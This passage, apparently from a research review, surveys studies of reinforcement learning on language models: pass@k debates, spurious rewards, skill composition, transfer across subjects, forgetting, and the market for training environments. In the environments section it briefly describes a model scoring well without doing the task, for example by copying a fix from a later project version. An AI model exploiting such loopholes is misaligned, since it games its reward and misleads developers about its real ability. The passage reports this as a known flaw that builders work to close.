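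Random rewards favour no answer on average, so it is less obvious why they should strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that stops a token's probability from moving too far in one round. The limit is relative to the token's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore holds back rare behaviour more than common behaviour. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and a later version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as its main explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead says that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

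The model may also have memorised some of the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to test problems that had leaked into the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that faulty rewards activate memorised shortcuts. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed models only the first 80% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 58.0% of the MATH500 problems, but none from AIME 2025, a newer competition. A Llama model correctly answered 2.8% of the MATH500 problems and none from AIME 2025.

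Correct rewards raised accuracy more than faulty ones on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Correct rewards also helped models that gained nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues' experiment shows that a large gain on an old benchmark may involve no new ability, but not that the grader is generally irrelevant. It also gives a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from Qwen models alone. That caution applies to both sides, since Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen models, as did Chen, Zheng and colleagues.

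### Lucky guesses and unequal tests

Critics of the pass@k comparison object that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A base model might benefit from such luck more than a trained one because its answers vary more.

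Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, at least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that seemed guessable. Of the hardest problems that remained, 5 of the base model's 6 had a sound solution, as did 4 of the trained model's 6. They excluded a seventh base-model problem as unclear. In programming, guessing a solution that passes all the tests is almost impossible, and the curves crossed there too. Luck therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though the AIME sample is too small to show how much luck contributes on that benchmark.

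Tu and colleagues report that RL's advantage often looks larger under a stricter version of pass@k that requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. They add that this has mostly happened when the training itself rewarded the reasoning.

Other measurement errors exaggerate what RL achieves. Some reports compare many attempts by the trained model with one by the base model. Others compare scores obtained with different prompts or versions of a benchmark. Tu and colleagues re-tested several published models under uniform conditions, averaging 32 attempts per problem. Open-RS3-1.5B, a small RL-trained model with a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, scored 30.9% in the re-test. Most of the other differences were smaller, and some models did better than their developers had reported. On a test of 30 problems, the random seed and sampling settings alone can change a score by three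 to five percentage points.

Models that have learned to reason at length also leave fewer questions unanswered, which can raise their scores without any new knowledge. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. Accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so answering more often does not fully explain R1's improvement. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, left 2,492 questions unanswered before reasoning training and 63 after, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted both times stayed at about 17%.

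### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether a trained model would eventually overtake its base model if training went on much longer. ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for an unusually long time on varied tasks. Its developers kept the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that the model could change more over the whole run.

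According to Tu and colleagues, the ProRL team found that their model reached solutions that sampling from the base model did not, with the largest gains where the base model had been weak. Tu and colleagues re-tested the ProRL model, and it solved 45.6% of AIME 2024 (its developers had reported 48.1%) and 33.9% of AIME 2025 (reported as 33.3%), but only 39.3% of Minerva (reported as 48.0%). These figures largely confirm that the model does well with one attempt, but they cannot show whether it solves problems the base model never would.

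ProRL's model was trained for longer and on more varied tasks than the models Yue and colleagues tested, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Its strongest results were on tasks where the base model did badly, which suggests that the findings may instead depend on the choice of test problems.

### Combining known skills

Most mathematics benchmarks resemble material that a model has already read, so it is hard to tell what counts as new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. For example, func_16 deletes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts each letter in angled quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b».

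The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each function separately until it could predict the function's output from its name alone. Then they trained the model with RL, rewarding only the correct final string. They divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other.

RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed under 25% on two nested functions and near zero on three. If combining functions required no separate skill and errors were independent, 90% accuracy on each function would give about 73% accuracy on three nested functions. The model evidently still had to learn how to combine them.

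RL on pairs of nested string functions taught the model to combine more functions than it had practised with. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs improved accuracy on three functions by less than one percentage point. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL on string pairs alone, a model that could already do the basic steps of Countdown solved 35% of puzzles at the three-function level of difficulty.

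Yuan and colleagues argue that this also explains the crossing curves. The trained model kept its advantage over many attempts on combinations that the base model almost never solved, but the base model caught up on easy ones. Averaging over a benchmark that mixes the two can hide the lasting advantage on hard combinations, an effect they call the "reranking illusion".

Several other studies also find that what the model practises matters. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RL on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but practice on single skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*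 (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that RL on Countdown helped the model solve problems with more numbers than it had practised with and problems whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure, though some structures remained difficult.

*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts Yuan and colleagues on one point. Its models could do each step of an algebra task separately, but RL on chains of three to five steps did not help unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-step chains. With those examples, RL extended the skill to longer chains. The results may differ because of the starting models. Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was probably trained on ordinary program code containing nested functions and got some combinations right before RL.

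*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for strings. When RL was applied directly to chains of four functions, accuracy stayed below 3%. A round of fine-tuning on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set, RL raised it from 48% to 61%. In all these experiments, RL extended the ability to combine skills, but only when the model already succeeded at least occasionally before RL.

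### A model with a known education

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, went further and controlled all the text their models were trained on. (Xiang Yue was not involved in the April paper.) They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems about subjects such as animals in a zoo. Software built each problem from a network of quantities, so the researchers knew exactly how many arithmetic operations it required. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

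The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained each one with RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and tested every model on easy, harder and very hard problems.

- **2 to 10 operations.** RL improved accuracy with one attempt. With 128 attempts, it brought no improvement, whichever problems the model had practised.
- **11 to 14 operations.** Here the base model succeeded occasionally. RL on problems of this difficulty raised pass@128.
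- **15 to 20 operations.** The base model almost never succeeded. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 here as well, so the models could solve longer problems than any they had practised.

The largest improvement in pass@128 was 42 points. Practice problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems at the "edge of competence", which a model usually fails in a single attempt but sometimes solves when given many. They also recommend updating the selection as the model improves.

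They also tested whether skills carried over to problems with the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the initial training data, RL on problems from both settings failed to make the model competent in the new one. When it made up 1%, all of it simple two-operation examples, RL worked even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. RL could teach the model to produce long solutions in a setting it barely knew, but could not teach it the setting's basic vocabulary and facts.

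Mid-training on material of the right difficulty can provide part of this foundation. With the same compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems.

### When each result holds, and whether it holds for frontier models

Zhang and colleagues' experiment reproduces both sides' findings in one model. RL mainly makes existing answers more likely when the initial training has covered the tasks well, as with the standard mathematics and programming tests Yue and colleagues used. It extends what a model can solve when the base model has the necessary basic skills but usually fails, and when the training problems are hard enough to require new combinations of those skills but easy enough for the model to solve some of them. Long training on problems the model has already mastered tends to make existing answers more likely rather than add ability.

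Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. Yuan and colleagues count a reliable new combination of old skills as a new skill. Someone who counts only unfamiliar methods invented from nothing could accept all their numbers and still say that RL adds no ability. The limit on attempts is also a choice, since any model given enough attempts would eventually write a correct solution by chance. Yue and colleagues use limits that are practical to run.

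The distinction matters less in practice for long tasks. A base model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time would complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. It would almost certainly fail all of a thousand attempts, and so appear incapable of the task. If RL did nothing except raise the success rate on each step to 95%, the model would complete the task in 36% of attempts. The string experiments show that success at combining skills can't always be predicted by multiplying the success rates for each skill, but they also show that RL can train a model to combine them.

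Experiments on small open models cannot establish how much each effect contributes at the frontier. Those with detailed before-and-after comparisons used models of 100 million to 32 billion parameters, mostly on single-answer problems. Follow-ups from 2026 have refined the explanations more than they have increased the scale. For example, Chen, Zheng and colleagues again used a 7-billion-parameter model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues with evidence from inside models, finding that RL changed the final outputs but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. Shao and colleagues expressly limit their claim to the amounts of computation available to open projects.

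Frontier developers can train for longer, on more varied problems and after more extensive mid-training. They also use environments in which the model acts over many steps and receives feedback, which Yue and colleagues suggest as a possible way past the limit they found. These differences could make new combinations more common, but frontier base models are also trained on more text, so more of the ability that RL appears to add may already be present. A direct test would give a frontier model hundreds of attempts at fresh problems immediately before and after RL, and grade the reasoning as well as the answers. Only the developers can run this test on closed models.

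## Whether training in one subject helps in others

RL on mathematics can extend the range of mathematics problems a model can solve, at least under favourable conditions. From mid-2025, several research groups tested whether this training also helps with medicine, law, finance or ordinary conversation. They used open models with up to 32 billion parameters and mostly tasks that need a single answer, so their results do not cover work in which a model acts over many steps.

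### What a benchmark's own test questions hide

Many benchmarks come with separate training and test questions, and developers often treat a good score on the test questions as evidence of generalisation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much the separation matters. They took three collections of mathematics problems and HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions. For each, they trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another, the "oracle", directly on the test questions. They then tested both copies on the test questions and calculated

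Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's accuracy − other copy's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

Under supervised fine-tuning, models trained on a benchmark's test questions outscored models trained on other questions by about 5% to 36%. Under RL, the difference ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RL rose from 68.8% to 74.0% on the MATH benchmark with either set of questions.

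Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test questions are too similar to the training questions to reveal differences in generalisation. But fine-tuning produced large gaps on the same questions, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. RL may also give a model little to memorise, because it provides a score rather than a written solution. Either way, a good score on the test questions shows transfer only to questions very similar to those used in training.

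To test transfer to less similar problems, the researchers sorted 44,785 problems by the similarity of their wording and content. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
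| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is more convincing than the losses at the far end. Each set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems.

Averages can also hide differences between easy and hard problems. The smaller model originally solved 22.5% of the hardest problems in a balanced test. RL on the easiest problems raised this to 32.5%, and RL on the hardest raised it to 47.5%. Accuracy on the easiest problems stayed between 92% and 98%. The larger model showed much smaller differences.

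In a last test, the researchers replaced a familiar rule in each problem with an invented one. One problem stated that the number of divisors of 12 is found by adding 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them. The RL-trained model still multiplied and answered 6 instead of 5. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones. Without a score for the model before RL, it is unclear whether RL caused the weakness, reduced it or had no effect on it.

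### Comparing released models with their starting points

A more direct approach is to test the same model on other subjects before and after RL. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for 18 released models whose developers had disclosed the training data. They used 16 benchmarks in three groups: mathematics, code, and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

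On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others, but results varied widely. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subject they were trained on, and six improved in the others.

Some of the largest changes are weak evidence about transfer. A 14-billion-parameter coding model gained 24 points outside its subject, but it had started below 8% on all five knowledge tests, which suggests it could barely produce a usable answer. A 7-billion-parameter coding model lost 23 points outside its subject, although it improved on all four mathematics benchmarks, one of the two medical tests and the table test. Its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal questions, fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of problems, so one large benchmark can outweigh several smaller ones.

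Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge tests. Training on either mathematics or code also improved performance on the other.

### Training on one subject at a time

Released models differ in their data, methods and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also trained three models themselves. All three started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They then trained each one on 40,000 problems from one subject group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on most of the benchmarks.

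| Benchmark | Before RL | After maths RL | After code RL | After knowledge RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
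| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

None of the three models made a statistically significant overall gain on benchmarks outside the group it was trained on. Training on mathematics improved scores on most of the code benchmarks but not the overall score on the knowledge tests. Among the knowledge tests, every kind of training raised scores on PubMedQA, lowered them on MedQA and FinBench, and left them almost unchanged on law.

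The model trained on knowledge questions got worse at the knowledge tests, although its training rewards rose by 71%. Multi-subject questions with short answers evidently did not prepare it for these tests in medicine and finance. Fino1-8B, a released finance model, also fell from 31.6% to 27.7% on FinBench and from 61.1% to 28.7% on LegalBench. So training on the wrong subject does not fully explain the weak results on knowledge tests.

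Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in the reasoning each subject needs. They had one language model solve 1,470 of the benchmark problems and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps between subjects using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge tests, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge tests. This ordering fits the transfer results, but it rests on only three comparisons, and the measure doesn't account for the knowledge each subject requires.

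Their variation using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also complicates the explanation. After training on mathematics, the model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.41 points elsewhere. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems cannot have taught it that much medicine. More likely, it learned to reason before answering or to state its answer in a form the grader could read. The gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was still about five points, as it was for the Qwen model.

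### Mathematics training on a model that only predicts text

The most optimistic of these results comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They first audited more than 20 released reasoning models using a "transferability index". For each test, they divided the change in score by the original score, and then averaged these relative gains within a group of tests. The index is

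transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that the other group improved along with mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following exact instructions, all nine fine-tuned models in the detailed comparison had a negative index, while five of the six RL-trained models had a positive one. But all six RL-trained models started from base models that only predict text, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from models already trained to follow instructions, so the fine-tuned models had more skill to lose and less room to improve.

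The controlled experiment removes this difference. Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy using RL with a reward for correct answers. They trained two others to imitate a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, one with the larger model's long reasoning included and one without it. The table shows average scores on the four tests in each group.

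| Group of tests | Before training | RL | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning (code, science, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Little reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense, spotting false claims) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

RL on mathematics alone improved scores on all eight other tests, but the gains varied widely. Scores rose from 29.7% to 40.6% in programming and from 42.6% to 57.7% in graduate-level science, but only from 37.6% to 40.2% in medicine.

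Most of the average gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about planning. The model scored 10.7% before training and 65.4% after RL, and both fine-tuned copies scored slightly higher than the RL model. A multiple-choice score as low as 10.7% suggests that the original model often failed to give a readable answer. Formatting problems probably also explain why one fine-tuned copy scored 2.3% at telling true statements from invented ones, since guessing between two options should score far higher.

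Tests of this kind also distort the index. The copy that imitated short solutions has an index of +741.5 for other reasoning, compared with +79.6 for the copy trained with RL, although the RL copy scored higher. The index divides by the gain in mathematics, and the imitating copy's gain was so small that the result was huge.

### How both results can be right

Hu and Huan's teams reached seemingly opposite conclusions, but they started from different models. Huan and colleagues applied RL to a model that had only learned to predict text. Such a model can improve on many tests at once just by learning to work through a question and give an answer. Hu and colleagues mostly studied models that could already do this, including the reasoning model in their own experiment, so there was less room for this general improvement.

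The Huan and Hu studies also tested different subjects. Code, science and planning make up most of Huan's "other reasoning", and Hu's results also show that mathematics helps with code. Huan's team did not test law or finance, which Hu's team counted as distant. Both teams tested medicine, where scores changed little in the controlled Qwen experiments. Huan's test showed a gain of 2.6 points, and Hu's showed one gain and one loss, each under three points.

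The two studies also use different measures of transfer. Hu and colleagues ask whether gains in other subjects match the gains in the training subject. Huan and colleagues count any positive change as transfer and stress the comparison with fine-tuning. The Llama model that gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere would count as weak generalisation by Hu's standard but successful transfer by Huan's.

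RL on mathematics seems to help noticeably with related subjects. It also seems to bring broader gains when the starting model is still poor at answering questions. The evidence for gains in law, finance or medicine is weak, particularly for a model that already reasons well.

### Why RL disturbs other abilities less

Much of RL's advantage over fine-tuning comes from preserving abilities the model already had, as in the experiments by Chu and colleagues. On Huan's tests that need little reasoning, the RL-trained model scored 24.2 points higher than the better of the two fine-tuned copies. It gained 7.5 points over the original model, and the fine-tuned copy lost 16.7. On the instruction-following test, RL barely changed the score, from 69.2% to 70.0%, while both kinds of fine-tuning lowered it to about 42%.

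*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied this kind of forgetting by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. Because training settings affect the outcome, the researchers trained dozens of copies and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that RL and fine-tuning could each reach. As RL improved the new skill, scores on the older ones barely changed. Fine-tuning reached similar levels of the new skill only when the older scores fell substantially, and they fell most when the new skill was mathematics.

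Their explanation rests on how far training moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure this with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. For new probabilities q and old ones p, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Keeping only its correct attempts gives 75% A and 25% B, with a divergence of ln 2.5, or 0.92. Imitating an expert who always uses B gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. The model would always be right in both cases, but imitation would have changed it much more.

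Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among models that are always right, the one that diverges least from the original model keeps its correct answers in their original proportions. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with rewards of 0 and 1 settles on the closest fully correct solution the model can represent. RL tends to stay close to the original model because it trains on answers the model already produces.

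The researchers tested the link between divergence and forgetting in a toy task, where they could run every method to completion. They took a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, and trained it to label digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many different answers were correct. They measured divergence with p and q swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly better. Divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

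Two further experiments separate the effect of RL from the effect of staying close to the original model. In the toy task, the researchers fine-tuned the network on the correct labels that differed least from its original outputs. This caused even less forgetting than RL did. They then compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two on-policy methods, which learn from the model's own current attempts, caused less forgetting than the two that used answers from elsewhere. Penalising wrong answers made little difference.

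A 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* similarly concludes that on-policy training is the main reason mathematics training carries over to other tasks, whether the training signal is a reward or an example to imitate. The contrast between RL and SFT is therefore partly about whether the model trains on its own answers or on answers from another source.

Huan and colleagues also measured how much training had changed their models. On the instruction-following test, KL divergence from the original model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after fine-tuning on short solutions. When asked to write a resignation email, the RL-trained model produced 14 tokens that the original would have ranked differently. A fine-tuned model produced 158, including "Wait" six times, so habits from mathematics had carried over to a task that did not need them.

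A third measurement fits less well. The researchers reduced the models' internal activity to two dimensions and calculated how far its average position moved. On the tests that need little reasoning, it moved nearly as far after RL (36.9 units) as after fine-tuning on long reasoning (38.2), yet the RL model averaged 53.2% on those tests and the fine-tuned model 21.1%. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that changes in internal activity predicted forgetting much less well than changes in outputs did. They do not explain why larger changes in outputs damage older skills, and they did not test frontier models.

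Low forgetting is useful because developers can add skills without constantly repairing old ones. But it does not imply transfer, since a model that training left unchanged would also forget nothing. The nearly flat scores on Shenfeld's unrelated benchmarks show that training preserved other abilities, not that the new skill improved them.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Developers usually train models on mathematics with answer checks and on open-ended requests with reward models, so if the second kind of training improves conversation, either the requests or the reward could be the cause. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the type of prompt and the type of reward separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time with the same RL method.

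The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions in many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The grader either compared the final answer with the known one, which required a small language model for the web questions, or was a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing the known answer. The table shows scores on a mathematics test, a programming test and two tests of open-ended conversation, in which a language model judges responses against those of another model.

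| Prompts | Grader | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

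The choice of prompts and grader made little difference in mathematics and programming. Training on mathematics problems raised the programming score by 24 points, and training on chat requests, graded without known answers, raised it almost as much. Training on just 1,000 chat requests raised the HumanEval score to 83.5. Gains this quick from such different training probably draw on abilities the base model already had. In mathematics, the gains went beyond tidier answers, as reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Training on mathematics still did better on the hardest competition problems, with 14.3% correct compared with 11.7% after chat training.

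The conversation scores depended on both the reward and the prompts. Replacing the answer check with a reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems, but 12.7 when they were web questions. Once a response to a mathematics problem has the right answer, it can't be made much more helpful or better written. Responses to chat requests can differ much more in these qualities, and training on chat requests produced the highest scores. No run combined chat requests with the answer check, because the check cannot grade requests that have no known answer.

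The results were similar with an 8-billion-parameter model. Chat training also still beat training on mathematics with an answer check when the judge was changed, but its lead on AlpacaEval fell from 31.3 points with the original judge to 13.0 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yin and colleagues also used a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting, and chat training still led by 77.0 to 62.8.

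These results partly support the claim that training on gradable tasks improves work that no program can grade. Training on mathematics with an answer check raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, which is 45% of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71% of the gain from chat training. But the starting model had again not yet learned to answer requests, so some of the improvement must come from learning to do so.

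Training on a larger set of gradable questions did not close the gap. Other researchers had trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model on questions from the web, using 46 times as many questions as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. It scored about the same as that model, with 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

The closest test of the claim for a modern assistant adds gradable training after chat training. Yin and colleagues gave further RL on mathematics, with an answer check, to the chat-trained model, which already scored well in conversation. Its Arena-Hard score rose only from 79.4 to 80.2, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Further RL on web questions changed both scores by less than one point. Similarly, the preference scores of DeepSeek's R1 had risen sharply only after the company trained it on general requests. So far, models that already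 converse well have become better at open-ended answers through training that rewards those answers directly.

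## The market for training environments and the argument of late 2025

If RL mainly improves a model at tasks like the ones it practised, a company that wants its model to handle spreadsheets has to give it spreadsheets to practise on. By 2025, AI companies were providing such practice on a large scale. That September, The Information reported that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. People disagreed about whether such spending was a route to general ability or a sign that models could not learn ordinary office skills any other way.

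### What the companies buy

Much of what outsiders know about this market comes from Barber and Denain's January 2026 account, which drew on information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Mathematics and programming tasks came first. Mathematics tasks are easy to produce because they need no simulated software, but one interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking, and a start-up founder said they transfer less well to other abilities. Programming remained a large market, and its tasks increasingly resembled a programmer's whole job, with a bug tracker and a code editor as well as the code.

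Office work was a major area of growth. The model might have to file an expense report, update customer records or make slides from a brief. Builders often copy a commercial product such as Slack for the model to practise in. One researcher complained that many of these copies are useless because their makers had a language model write them hastily and left them full of bugs.

Specialised start-ups and older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge sell environments, and the older suppliers can staff a large project quickly. AI companies also build their own, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews and from published estimates they cite.

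| Purchase | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Contract with a supplier | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per quarter |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

If tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation per task during training. Since this is more than the price of the task, buying a faulty task because it is cheap can waste more money than it saves.

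Buyers care most that a high score means the model really did the task. In a badly prepared programming task, for instance, the model can look up a later version of the project and copy the fix. Finding such loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

The model also has to succeed occasionally. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 8 rollouts contains at least one success 15% of the time, compared with 73% for a group of 64, so large groups make much harder tasks usable. Buyers also like a range of difficulty, so that the model can later solve some tasks it always fails at first. They may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

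Quality control is the hardest part of expanding. Suppliers can find experts to write tasks, but they struggle to manage the experts and make sure they aren't leaving the work to a language model.

### Tests as a guide to training

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, discussed a puzzle about the models of the time with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The models did very well on hard tests, but a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

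Sutskever's main explanation starts with how developers choose training data. For text prediction, they use all the text they can get, so they hardly have to choose. For RL, they have to decide which environments to build, and he thinks they take ideas from the tests they want a new model to look good on. This does harm because, in his view, practice on one task doesn't improve many others, and models generalise far worse than people do.

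Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then on generated variations.

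The analogy describes the problem but does little to explain it, since Sutskever could say only that the second student has "it". Patel distinguished this quality from what a model gains from text prediction, which he compared to the first student's 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever doubted that text prediction had a close human counterpart. He noted that people learn mathematics and programming reliably, although evolution cannot have prepared them for either, and concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, not just more built-in knowledge.

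His account of how companies choose environments is partly hearsay, but people who build them describe something similar. Niederman, Yang and Erdil of Mechanize say in their discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* that a test for a model has the same parts as a training environment. Yann Dubois, who co-leads an OpenAI team that works on the later stages of training, goes further in The Transcript Desk's *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*. He says that anyone who builds a test has also built a way to generate training data, and that developers end up training on that kind of data even when they aren't aiming at the test.

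Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same connection in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Benchmarks are tasks that a program can grade, so companies can easily build training environments that closely resemble them. A high score may then show only that the company trained its model on tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

Karpathy had given a more general account a month earlier, in a post that MarketNews republished. He argued that traditional software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. A model can practise a task well if it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score. He expects fast progress on such tasks, perhaps beyond the level of the best experts. On other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that the model generalises, so models end up with uneven abilities.

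This fits o1, which beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and programming but not in personal writing. Yet a program could grade many tasks that no company has trained models on. According to a MarketNews summary of an interview, Karpathy later added a second condition, that developers must also have given the task attention in training. For example, GPT-4's improvement at chess may have come from extra chess data rather than greater general intelligence.

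### Why teach skills in advance?

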